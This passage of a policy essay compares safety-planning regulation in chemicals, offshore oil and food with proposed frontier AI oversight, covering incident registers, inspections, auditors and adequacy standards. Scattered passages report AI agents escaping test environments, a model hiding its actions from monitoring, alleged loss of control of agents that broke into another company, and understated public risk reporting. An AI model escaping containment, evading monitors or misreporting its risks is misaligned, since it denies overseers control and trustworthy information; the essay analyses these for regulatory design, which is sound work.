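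The two percentages raise a further doubt. If they cover the same chemicals, then by 1999 firms were using 59% as much as before and releasing 13% as much, so releases per pound used had fallen by about 78%. Most of the improvement came from releasing a smaller share of the chemicals used, whereas the law was mainly about using less. Federal air regulation was also pushing firms to cut releases, and Bui and Kapon estimate that chemicals covered by the Clean Air Act make up about half of the releases in the national inventory by weight.

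Threshold effects could also account for some of the fall. If the upper estimate of 40% applied to these figures, the true fall in emissions would still be large, but about 52% instead of 87%.

An industry can also get cleaner because plants with older technology close. Stavins and Miller's project found that this happened in chlorine manufacturing. Environmental regulation reduced demand for chlorine, and plants with older technology shut down. The share of cleaner technology rose even though the regulation did not lead existing plants to adopt it. An evaluation that doesn't check for such closures could easily credit a planning law with the improvement.

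Massachusetts fits the model in which a duty to plan works by revealing changes that save the firm money. Several conference participants doubted that such a duty could do more. They thought the biggest environmental improvements required large investments or a different business strategy, and that firms would make these changes only if a regulator demanded a particular technology or a strict result.

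### Accidents at sites with hazardous chemicals

PSM and RMP require covered sites to act on their plans as well as write them. Coglianese and Lazer report general agreement that the two programmes improved safety practices, and both industry and unions have supported them. Their only figure for losses is a 40% fall in damage claims in the chemical industry between 1987 and 1997.

The dates make that figure hard to use. OSHA adopted PSM in 1992, halfway through the period, and sites didn't have to submit their first RMP plans until 1999. RMP can't have caused much of the decline, and PSM had at most five years to contribute. A single large explosion can also dominate a year's claims, so the size of the decline depends heavily on the starting year.

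RMP did produce better data on accidents, because each site's plan must list its accidents from the previous five years. Paul Kleindorfer of the University of Pennsylvania analysed nearly 2,000 accidents at more than 15,000 facilities. According to Coglianese and Nash, he found that economic conditions, regulation and the surrounding community all had an important influence on accident and injury rates.

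That helps to explain why some sites have more accidents than others, but it doesn't show whether RMP prevented any. The first plans described accidents from before the programme took effect. Sites outside RMP don't file accident histories, so researchers have no matching record for a comparison group. Bennear avoided this problem by using the Toxics Release Inventory, which was separate from the planning laws.

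There were enough accidents for researchers to have measured RMP's effect on ordinary accidents quite well with a proper comparison group. If the 2,000 accidents occurred over five years at 15,000 sites, each site had about a 2.7% chance of an accident in any year, and the country had about 400 accidents a year. Chance alone would typically move that total up or down by about 20, the square root of 400. A 10% reduction would mean 40 fewer accidents a year, which would become fairly clear after a few years.

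The programme's paperwork seems cheap. One conference participant guessed that it took nearly 100,000 hours of management time a year nationwide, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. That averages less than seven hours for each of the 15,000 sites. Preventing even a few serious accidents would justify the cost, but such a low average also suggests that some sites don't think very hard about their plans.

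EPA's changes to RMP make the programme harder to evaluate. EPA expanded the programme's accident-prevention requirements in March 2024, then published a proposal in February 2026 to revise them, including the rules on when a site must analyse safer technologies and alternatives. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) identifies 14 substantive issues in the proposal and explains that it would rescind several of the most significant 2024 amendments.

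The public could comment until 11 May, according to EPA's web page *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule*. In August, the page still directed sites to the 2024 requirements. The law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in 2026. Sites had until 2027 to comply with many of the 2024 requirements, so EPA may repeal them before anyone can find out whether they prevent accidents.

### Texas City and Piper Alpha

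Both programmes covered BP's refinery in Texas City, where an explosion on 23 March 2005 killed 15 workers and injured about 180 other people. Operators who were restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which ignited. The Chemical Safety Board found that a faulty gauge had given the operators false readings and that a high-level alarm had failed to sound. The workers who died were in or near trailers that the company had placed close to the unit.

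PSM already covered most of this by requiring the refinery to maintain its equipment, follow its start-up procedures and review changes to the site. The disaster is therefore better evidence that the refinery failed to carry out the programme than that the programme left out a hazard. It also shows that a legal duty to act, which Massachusetts doesn't impose, doesn't ensure that companies will act.

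Britain adopted a stricter approach after explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. After a public inquiry, the government required operators to submit a safety case for each offshore installation and have the regulator accept it before they could operate the installation. No platform in British waters has had a disaster on that scale since.

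Safety cases are not the only possible explanation for the 38 years without another disaster like Piper Alpha, though they often get the credit. Britain also gave offshore safety to a different regulator, and operators fitted valves that could cut off the gas in their pipelines, which had fed the fire on Piper Alpha. The disaster had also shocked the industry. Even without these other explanations, the absence of another disaster would be weaker evidence for safety cases than it seems.

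### Why a quiet decade proves so little

Suppose disasters happen independently of one another, at an average rate of *r* a year. The chance of having none in *t* years is:

P(no disaster) = e^(−rt)

If disasters come once every ten years on average, *r* is 0.1, and the chance of a decade without one is e^(−1), or 37%. If regulation halves the rate, the chance rises to e^(−0.5), or 61%. A decade without a disaster is therefore only 1.65 times as likely when regulation halves the rate as when it has no effect.

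| Disasters in ten years | Chance if regulation does nothing | Chance if it halves the rate | How far this favours one view |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 61% | 1.65 to 1 that it works |
| One | 37% | 30% | 1.2 to 1 that it does nothing |
| Two or more | 26% | 9% | 2.9 to 1 that it does nothing |

Someone who starts out 50% confident in the regulation should be about 62% confident after a decade without a disaster. One disaster should reduce their confidence only to about 45%. People tend to react far more strongly and treat a single explosion as proof that a whole system of regulation has failed.

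It would take about 60 years without a disaster to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the regulation. If platform disasters like Piper Alpha would otherwise have happened once every 20 years, Britain's 38 years without one give odds of about 2.6 to 1 in favour of its reforms. This is some evidence for the reforms as a whole, but it doesn't show that the safety cases were responsible.

Investigating how a disaster happened is usually more informative than counting disasters. The number of explosions at Texas City is almost no help in judging process safety management (PSM), but the faulty gauge, the alarm that failed to sound and the badly placed trailers show which duties the refinery neglected. Investigators mostly study failures, however, so they learn less about plans that prevented explosions.

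The statistical problem is worse for AI, because there are too few leading developers for their combined records to give useful numbers. The systems also change so quickly that 60 years of evidence, or even ten, would mostly concern models no longer in use.

### Counting smaller events instead

Instead of disasters, evaluators can count smaller events that could have become disasters, such as gas leaks that didn't ignite. If one leak in 1,000 causes an explosion, a programme that halves the number of leaks should also halve explosions, and there are enough leaks to measure the change.

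This works only if the ratio between small events and large ones stays the same. A plant might replace the leaky seals that cause most of its small leaks but do nothing about the overfilled tower that could destroy the unit. At Texas City, BP's managers relied heavily on the rate of personal injuries, such as those from falls, which was misleadingly low. The vent stack had released flammable material several times in the years before the explosion, which was a far more relevant warning. The National Academies' warning about near misses concerned this sort of weak correlation.

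Reports also depend on whether people notice an event and whether they admit to it:

reports = events × share noticed × share reported

Suppose an AI developer's agents get around their restrictions 100 times in a year. Staff notice 40 of these cases and report half of them, so the public record shows 20. A new law then makes the developer plan properly. The number of cases falls to 50, and staff notice 80% of them and report three quarters of those. The public record now shows 30 cases, an increase of 50%, even though the actual number has halved.

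A law can just as easily improve reported results without improving actual performance. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* found that when programmes made pollution easier for regulators to monitor, reported releases could go up or down, depending on whether regulators could verify the figures. Bui and Kapon similarly found that plants responded to filing fees and reporting penalties only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. If a developer is penalised for each incident it reports and nobody can check its logs, it is likely to report fewer incidents regardless of how its agents behave.

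The legal definition of an incident creates a threshold like the ones in Massachusetts. Most kinds of "critical safety incident" in the three state laws require actual harm, so an agent's failed attempt to break out of a test environment will often fall outside the definition, even though knowing about such near misses would help a regulator. Developers may publish these cases voluntarily, but then the count depends on how open they are, and a developer that publishes none can look safer than one that publishes some. If California's allegations against OpenAI are right, the public saw at most about a third of the cases in which the company lost control of agents during testing.

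Incident counts for AI also need a measure of use. If a developer reports 20 incidents in a million agent sessions one year and 40 in four million the next, the count has doubled but the rate has halved. Even the rate can mislead if the agents have moved from writing emails to running payment systems, since each incident could now do more damage. A new model can change the ratio between near misses and disasters within months, while a refinery tower may do much the same job for decades.

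Unlike refineries, AI developers can safely stage incidents to test their monitoring. Suppose a developer secretly adds 50 fake escape attempts to its logs and its monitoring catches 30 of them. The monitoring seems to catch 60% of attempts, so if it also catches 24 real ones, the developer can estimate that about 40 took place. The estimate will be too low if real attempts are harder to spot than fake ones, as they would be if a model were trying to hide its actions. It is still much better than assuming there were only 24.

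The best model for an AI incident register is probably the Toxics Release Inventory, despite its flaws. Bennear could study planning laws because plants in every state reported the same things, whether or not they had to plan. An AI register would likewise need to use one definition of an incident, include blocked attempts, and collect reports from developers both inside and outside the planning law. It would also have to start before the planning duties do. It is too late to collect a baseline in California, where the duties took effect in January 2026, but not in Illinois, where large developers don't have to publish their frameworks until January 2028.

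## What the regulator must be able to check

A developer's safety plans and incident reports are of little use to a regulator that can't check them. The regulator has to judge whether the plan would control the hazards, whether staff follow it, and whether the firm's records are true. A firm can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a meat plant might follow a plan that overlooks cooling, or write a good plan and invent the temperature readings.

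| What the regulator checks | In a roast beef plant | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the plan is good | Would 112 minutes at 130°F kill enough *Salmonella*? | Would the planned barriers keep a model off the internet? |
| Whether staff follow it | Do they cook every batch that long? | Do they stop a job when monitoring detects a breach? |
| Whether the records are true | Was the oven at 130°F when the log says it was? | Do the reported test results match the raw logs? |

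Judging a plan takes expertise, but an expert can do much of it at a desk. To find out whether staff follow the plan, someone usually has to watch them work. To check whether the records are accurate, the regulator needs a measurement that the firm doesn't control, such as a reading from the inspector's own thermometer.

### What inspectors found in seafood plants

The most detailed evidence comes from seafood. *Was It Something I Ate?* (Alberini, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2005) analysed 14,255 inspections of 4,443 American plants from December 1997, when FDA's seafood HACCP rule took effect, to June 2002. Inspectors found at least one HACCP failure in 46% of inspections and at least one failure under the older sanitation rules in 64%.

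Bad plans seem to have been about as common as badly followed ones. For bacteria and other pathogens, about 12% of inspections found a missing or inadequate critical limit, and a similar share found missing or inadequate monitoring records. In 7%, the plant had failed to identify a likely hazard at all. Alberini and colleagues also cite a 2001 review of a sample of 97 inspection records by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In that sample, 16% to 23% of the plans were inadequate, and plants had carried out 12% to 31% of the plans inadequately.

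In 16.6% of inspections, the plant's sanitation records didn't match the conditions the inspector saw. An inspector can check sanitation records on the spot by comparing the cleaning log with the worktop, but can't check HACCP records, such as last month's cooking temperatures, that way. The figure therefore shows that false or careless records were common, but not how many HACCP records were wrong.

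GAO also complained that too many inspections covered only paperwork, because the plant wasn't processing the relevant product that day. An AI regulator that visited between training runs would have the same problem, because it could read the procedure for stopping a job but not see whether anyone used it. One remedy would be to have the developer stage an escape attempt while the regulator watches the response.

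### Why the threat of a visit did so little

FDA said it would concentrate its inspections on the products most likely to make people ill, but it didn't concentrate on the plants with the worst records. A plant with a HACCP violation waited about 10% longer for its next inspection than a similar plant without one, and a plant that lacked a required plan waited 16% longer. The average gap between visits was 610 days, so a 10% longer wait meant roughly two extra months.

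Inspectors may have been giving these plants time to fix their problems, but the same plants tended to fail again. Alberini and colleagues estimate that a HACCP violation at one inspection raised the chance of another at the next from 41% to 54%. Plant size mattered most for the timing of visits. The time between inspections for plants with sales above $1 million was less than half that for the smallest plants. Inspecting large plants more often is defensible because more people eat what they sell.

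The published version of the study is slightly more favorable to FDA. The abstract of the 2005 working paper reports no targeting by product risk or past compliance, although the detailed results show inspectors returned to smoked-fish plants 22% sooner. The abstract of the published version, Alberini, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2008), reports "some evidence" of targeting by product risk, but still none by past compliance.

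Both versions find that the threat of an inspection made plants more likely to comply with the sanitation rules but had no significant effect on HACCP compliance. The economists estimated how likely each plant was to be inspected at a given time, then checked whether plants with a likelier inspection had fewer violations. The working paper's HACCP estimate pointed towards better compliance and was about 40% of the size of the sanitation estimate, but it was too imprecise to rule out no effect. These results don't show that inspections can't improve planning.

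Such a difference would still make sense, because a plant can clean its floors before an expected inspection, but repairing a hazard analysis takes knowledge that a small processor may not have. The data also come from the rule's first four years, when plants and inspectors were still learning how HACCP worked.

### Better inspections and more inspections

Alberini and colleagues use a simple model that helps to explain what inspections need to achieve. Let *a* be the effort a firm really puts into safety. The inspector doesn't see *a*, but something close to it:

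y = a + (1 − m)ε

Here *ε* is a random error that averages zero, and *m* is the precision of the monitoring. As *m* approaches 1, the inspector sees the firm's true effort. The regulator can raise *m* with more visits or longer and more intrusive ones.

Suppose a firm's plan calls for an effort of 100, and the regulator fines the firm if an inspector observes less than that. The table shows the chance of a fine when the inspector's errors are large (a standard deviation of 20) and when they are small (a standard deviation of 5).

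| True effort | Chance of a fine, large errors | Chance of a fine, small errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 69% | 98% |
| 110 | 31% | 2% |

A firm that raises its effort from 90 to 110 cuts its chance of a fine by 38 percentage points if the regulator's errors are large, and by 95 points if they are small. The same fine therefore gives the firm two and a half times as much reason to improve when errors are small, so precision is especially valuable where a legislature has set fines low.

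The model assumes that the errors are as likely to favour the firm as to count against it. That assumption fails if the firm decides what the inspector sees. If the firm puts in an effort of 90 but alters its records to show 110, an inspector who reads them carelessly will fine it 31% of the time, and one who reads them precisely only 2% of the time. Reading false records more precisely makes the firm less likely to be punished, so a regulator has to be able to check that the records are accurate before it puts effort into reading them closely.

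### Inspectors who visit every day

Meat inspection shows that frequent visits don't make up for a lack of expertise. FSIS inspectors visit processing plants every working day. GAO nevertheless reported in 2002 that 44 of 47 plants reviewed more closely had significant violations, and that 42 of them had incomplete hazard analyses. These 47 plants are a tiny share of those FSIS inspects, so the figures may not describe the whole industry.

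An inspector who knows how to check a temperature or spot a dirty carcass can miss an incomplete hazard analysis for years, because nothing in the plant looks wrong. Few people could judge the analyses, and two FSIS district offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

### Approve, file or inspect

A regulator can read a plan before the firm may operate, when the firm files it, or when an inspector visits:

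| When the regulator sees the plan | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before the firm may operate | British offshore safety cases | It is slow, and officials may hesitate to criticise a plan they approved |
| When the firm files it | EPA's Risk Management Program | Officials may never read it |
| When an inspector visits | OSHA's process safety management | A firm may use a bad plan for years |

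Prior approval offers the most protection in principle because it catches a bad plan before anyone relies on it, but it works only if the approver understands the plan. Supervisors approved German banks' risk models that underpredicted defaults, and the independent adviser on the Nimrod approved work without reading the reports behind it.

Approval also suits hazards that stay much the same over time, such as those on an offshore platform. An AI developer might give a model new tools every month. If each change needed approval, the regulator would either delay many harmless changes or approve changes with little scrutiny. Whether the regulator should be able to block a release is a separate question that depends on having a test of what is safe enough.

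A regulator overseeing thousands of plants has to choose what to read. FDA and state inspectors made nearly 3,800 seafood HACCP inspections in 2001 but reached fewer than 1,900 plants. Frontier AI has perhaps ten developers. If each produces seven substantial safety documents a year, and two specialists spend two weeks on each document, the reviews would take 280 person-weeks, or about six people working full time. A regulator could require developers to file every plan and every important revision, and read them all.

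California's SB 53 takes the easier step of requiring large developers to publish their frameworks, but it doesn't require any agency to judge whether a framework is adequate. Watchdog groups have done some of this work, as the Midas Project did with GPT-5.3-Codex. They can compare a developer's promises with its published reports, but they can't look at its logs.

### What the AI regulators have

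The EU has the strongest powers on paper. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on their developers since 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the office can now demand documents and information, evaluate models and require access to them, order corrective measures and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can evaluate models before their release.

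These powers cover the regulator's three tasks fairly well. Documents let officials judge a plan, and access to the model lets them repeat the developer's tests instead of accepting its results. The Commission has also opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations. The channel could be the best way to learn that staff are ignoring a plan, because an insider sees what happens between inspections.

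The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), which is plenty for reading plans but not for investigating them. METR needed about 27 person-weeks, the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, to examine one question at one company. A yearly review of that size on five kinds of risk at ten developers would take about 30 people, nearly the whole unit. That estimate doesn't include testing unreleased models, which METR didn't do itself.

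Thirty specialists at $400,000 each would cost $12 million a year, or 0.06% of the revenue of a single developer with sales of $20 billion. Finding them would be harder than paying them, because the people who understand frontier training best mostly work for the firms the regulator would be checking.

The powers also don't help if the regulator doesn't know when to use them. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. The AI Office didn't yet have its enforcement powers, but a power to ask for documents is most useful when an official already suspects that a particular document exists.

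In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the federal body that tests advanced models. When the department gave the centre its current name in June 2025, it told the centre to work through voluntary agreements with developers. Voluntary testing can produce good technical work, and companies may share more with testers who can't fine them. But a developer can withdraw when the questions become awkward, which is when a regulator most needs the answers.

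In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of risks from internal use, while the attorney general brings cases. SB 53 gives neither a routine right to test a model or inspect a developer's systems. New York's new office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which has long examined banks, and Illinois will rely partly on outside auditors, but neither arrangement is in force yet.

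California's November suit against OpenAI is the most prominent enforcement action so far. The state alleges failures in all three tasks: safeguards were inadequate, staff didn't follow policies, and public disclosures left out most of the incidents. However, the state sued only after an attack on another company had exposed the problem, whereas inspections are supposed to find such failures earlier.

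### Auditors whom the firm pays

A government short of experts can make firms hire outside auditors, but an auditor who wants to be hired again may report what the client wants to hear. The best evidence on this is a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

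Gujarat already required many industrial plants to have their pollution audited every year. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the bill. The economists worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants, and randomly moved about half of them to a different system for two years. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of money from the plant.
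- Other technicians returned to a random sample of plants and measured the same pollutants again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, plants chose their own auditors, who reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

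The better audits made reports more honest and also led the plants to cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations. The same audit firms reported more truthfully at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one, so the problem was mostly the incentives rather than a shortage of honest or competent auditors.

The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements had the most effect. Its auditors' readings were also easier to check than AI auditors' findings often are, because a technician could put a probe into the same chimney and compare the results. An AI regulator could rerun a sample of tests or have a second team read the same logs, but neither would verify an auditor's overall judgement that a model is unlikely to deceive its developer.

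In Illinois, a ban on auditors with a financial interest in the developer may therefore not be enough. An auditor with no shares in the company still has a reason to please it if the company chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The state could collect the fees itself and assign auditors at random. This would require enough qualified firms, though, because a developer would soon know all of them well if only three could do the work.

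### Licensed private regulators

Some proposals would give private bodies a much larger role than auditing. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) suggest that governments set the outcomes they want, license private regulators to achieve them, and require AI companies to buy regulatory services from one of them. The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. They could also pay higher salaries than a government and change their rules faster.

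*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a voluntary arrangement. A developer that met the standards of a government-authorised private body would get some protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. The government would oversee these bodies and could take away their authorisation.

Both proposals are sensible responses to the shortage of expertise, but they bring back the problem Gujarat had. If a developer can choose its regulator, a private regulator can win customers by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark would have the government check whether each private regulator achieved the required outcomes. That would work well for pollution, where the government can measure the outcome, but it can't do so for rare AI catastrophes, for the same reasons that rule out a performance standard.

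Assigning developers to private regulators at random would remove the regulators' incentive to be lenient, but also most of the competition that was supposed to improve their methods. As a compromise, a government could let developers choose their regulator and recheck a random sample of the regulators' work. It would then need expert staff of its own, though fewer.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

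METR's work on Anthropic shows how much an outside evaluator can find out, and how hard it can be for anyone else to check its findings. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had already reviewed some of the company's risk reports with less access, so those reviews are a useful comparison.

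In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. METR was judging the quality of an argument, which an expert can often do by reading it closely.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal August report, and the reviewers describe it as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. A review of this kind can't establish whether the underlying records are right, however good the reviewers are.

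For the November assessment, METR had access from 12 August to 29 October. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, and data on computing and staff numbers, and it interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

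*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic could turn down individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. METR could compare Anthropic's records with one another and question the people who made them, but it didn't produce its own test results for those models.

METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though its evaluators would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the benchmark estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

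Access to both staff and data seems to have been important. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An evaluator who had only interviewed staff could have greatly overestimated the overall speedup, since a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

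### The August report

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and thought it understated the acceleration. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". The private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2, and it thought that figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

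METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference is small, and Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its own best estimate. But a reader of the public report would probably have concluded that the company was comfortably below two, when it was very close to two and unsure which side it was on.

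METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low. It also says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR found the problem by comparing what Anthropic told the public with what it said internally. Checking whether the company had published a risk report on time could not have revealed it. A regulator could make this comparison routine by requiring developers to hand over the internal version of every public safety document. Developers might respond by writing blander internal reports, so the regulator would also need to see some of the raw data.

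### Who may see the evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR could also share its main conclusions freely, but it reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss, but still leaves readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

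Anthropic said it redacted the information because it was confidential and could help other AI developers go faster. This is a better argument than most appeals to commercial secrecy, because if the assessment describes which uses of AI speed up research the most, publishing it could speed up the process that worries METR. But the redaction also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of it was for safety.

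Unlike the auditors in Gujarat's old system, METR took no payment from the company it evaluated, Anthropic, and was willing to criticise it. METR also kept its access after its critical review in May. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews. But Anthropic still chose its evaluator, decided what to show it and controlled what it could publish. A company with more to hide could choose a less critical evaluator, or none at all.

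The redactions also prevent the kind of repeat measurement that kept auditors honest in Gujarat. A second team can redo METR's analysis of the public benchmarks, but not its analysis of the evidence it found most persuasive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for the full report.

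A committee of the British House of Commons has already asked Anthropic for the material redacted from METR's report. On 4 December, Anthropic refused to provide either the unredacted report or the missing information. In the company's reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and calls this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

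The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter also headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there is a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this doesn't rule out showing it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne's distinction seems right, and it matters more for a regulator than for a committee of politicians. Bank supervisors routinely see information that would be valuable to a bank's competitors, and the law requires them to keep it secret. The EU's AI Act likewise requires the Commission to protect trade secrets in the documents it obtains. Every extra reader adds some risk of a leak, and a foreign government might try to steal the material, so a regulator would need good security. It could leave the most sensitive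 files on the developer's premises and send staff to read them there.

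## Deciding what counts as safe enough

A developer can analyse its hazards, follow its plan, keep accurate records and still accept too much risk. To prevent this, a law needs an adequacy standard, a test of whether a plan controls risk well enough. Lawmakers can set a measurable limit on risk, let officials stop dangerous work, or require firms to reduce risk as far as is reasonable. Any of these can bring back the fixed capability categories that planning duties were supposed to make unnecessary.

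### As far as is reasonably practicable

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers, and anyone else their work might harm, "so far as is reasonably practicable". The meaning of that phrase comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when an unsupported underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The owner must make this comparison before an accident happens.

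A firm therefore has to adopt a control when:

c ≤ d × Δp × H

Here *c* is the cost of the control, *Δp* is how much it reduces the probability of harm, and *H* is the harm expressed in money. The multiplier *d* is the ratio of cost to benefit above which the disproportion is gross. The Act doesn't specify *d*. For the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, suggested up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

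Suppose a £5 million barrier on an oil platform would last 20 years and cut the yearly chance of an explosion that kills 50 workers from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 10,000. On average it would save 0.4 lives. At £2 million a life, the benefit is £800,000, so the barrier costs about six times its benefit. The operator would have to install it if *d* were 10, but not if *d* were 3.

In a prosecution, the authorities must show that the employer exposed people to a real risk. The employer must then prove that it wasn't reasonably practicable to do more. Under OSHA's general duty clause, by contrast, the agency must prove that a feasible fix existed.

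### When nobody knows the probability

The British test is hard to apply to AI catastrophes because *Δp* is so uncertain. Take again a $500 million control against a $2 trillion catastrophe. If it cuts the chance by 1 in 1,000, the developer must adopt it. If it cuts the chance by only 1 in 100,000, the benefit is $20 million, and the developer can refuse even when *d* is 10. Well-informed people could easily disagree about AI risk by a factor of 100.

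Most cases would then depend on who had the burden of proof. A developer that can't estimate the probability can't prove gross disproportion, so on a literal reading it would have to adopt every control that might help. If the regulator had the burden instead, it could rarely require anything. The British rule seems better for severe risks, because the developer has most of the evidence and would have a reason to produce it, but a court would struggle to say when the developer had done enough.

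HSE often avoids the calculation by asking whether a firm followed established good practice. That works for scaffolding because thousands of firms have put it up for decades. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so good practice might mean little more than what they already do.

HSE also publishes rough limits. It generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable whatever the cost of reducing it. Because these limits classify risks rather than technologies, a regulator could use them without capability categories if it could calculate the risk from a model. Since it can't, it would probably end up publishing guidance on which models need which controls. That guidance would reintroduce capability categories, although a regulator can revise guidance faster than a legislature can revise a statute.

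### Whether any AI law requires adequate safety

ARI argues that no current law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks of frontier AI adequately. This is true of the three American state laws, which require a developer to write a plan and follow it. New York came closest to requiring more. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban.

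The EU's AI Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, and under the EU's code of practice, they should proceed only if the remaining risk is acceptable. But providers write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so the strength of the standard depends on how critically the Commission reviews those criteria.

### The limit that Supreme Beef broke

A measurable limit avoids arguments about what is reasonable. FSIS set such limits for *Salmonella* when it introduced HACCP, and enforced them by testing each plant's finished meat. For ground beef the limit was 7.5%, and a plant passed if no more than five of 53 samples were positive. If a plant failed three sets of tests in a row, FSIS treated its HACCP plan as inadequate and suspended inspection, without which the plant couldn't legally sell meat.

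The rule gave plants some protection from bad luck. A plant with a true contamination rate of exactly 7.5% has about a 20% chance of failing one set, but less than a 1% chance of failing three. At a true rate of 20.8%, the chance of failing all three rises to about 93%.

Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas company that ground beef, put its HACCP plan into effect in June 1998. In the first set of tests, 47% of its samples contained *Salmonella*, according to the appeals court's opinion in the case that followed, *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (Higginbotham, 2001). In the second set, 20.8% did. The company appealed to FSIS, saying that its own tests on parallel samples showed 7.5%, but FSIS rejected the appeal. When the third set was also going badly, FSIS decided to withdraw its inspectors, and the company sued.

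Supreme Beef won at trial and on appeal. The law let the department withhold approval from meat prepared in insanitary conditions that might have "rendered" it harmful. The judges read "rendered" to mean that the harm must arise inside the plant. Supreme Beef blamed the *Salmonella* on the beef trimmings it had bought, and FSIS couldn't rule that out because it had tested only the finished product. Under the law, *Salmonella* in raw beef also didn't count as harmful in itself, since ordinary cooking kills it. Higginbotham explained that the standard was invalid because it regulated a plant's raw materials, not because it measured *Salmonella*.

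After the trial court's decision, Agriculture Secretary Dan Glickman called the standard a clear success that had helped cut *Salmonella* on raw meat and poultry by up to 50%, and said virtually all plants had met it (*Statement by Secretary of Agriculture Dan Glickman on Supreme Beef Decision*, 2000). In December 2001, the appeals court took away the department's authority to close plants for exceeding the limit (CIDRAP News, *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat*, 2001). FSIS kept testing, and later got chicken plants to improve greatly by publishing their results.

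FSIS had based the limit on the national rate of contamination, so even before the ruling, a plant passed by being about as clean as average, whether or not its beef was safe. An AI limit based on how often the average developer's agents break their restrictions would have the same flaw, because every developer could meet it even if all of them were dangerous.

### The poultry proposal

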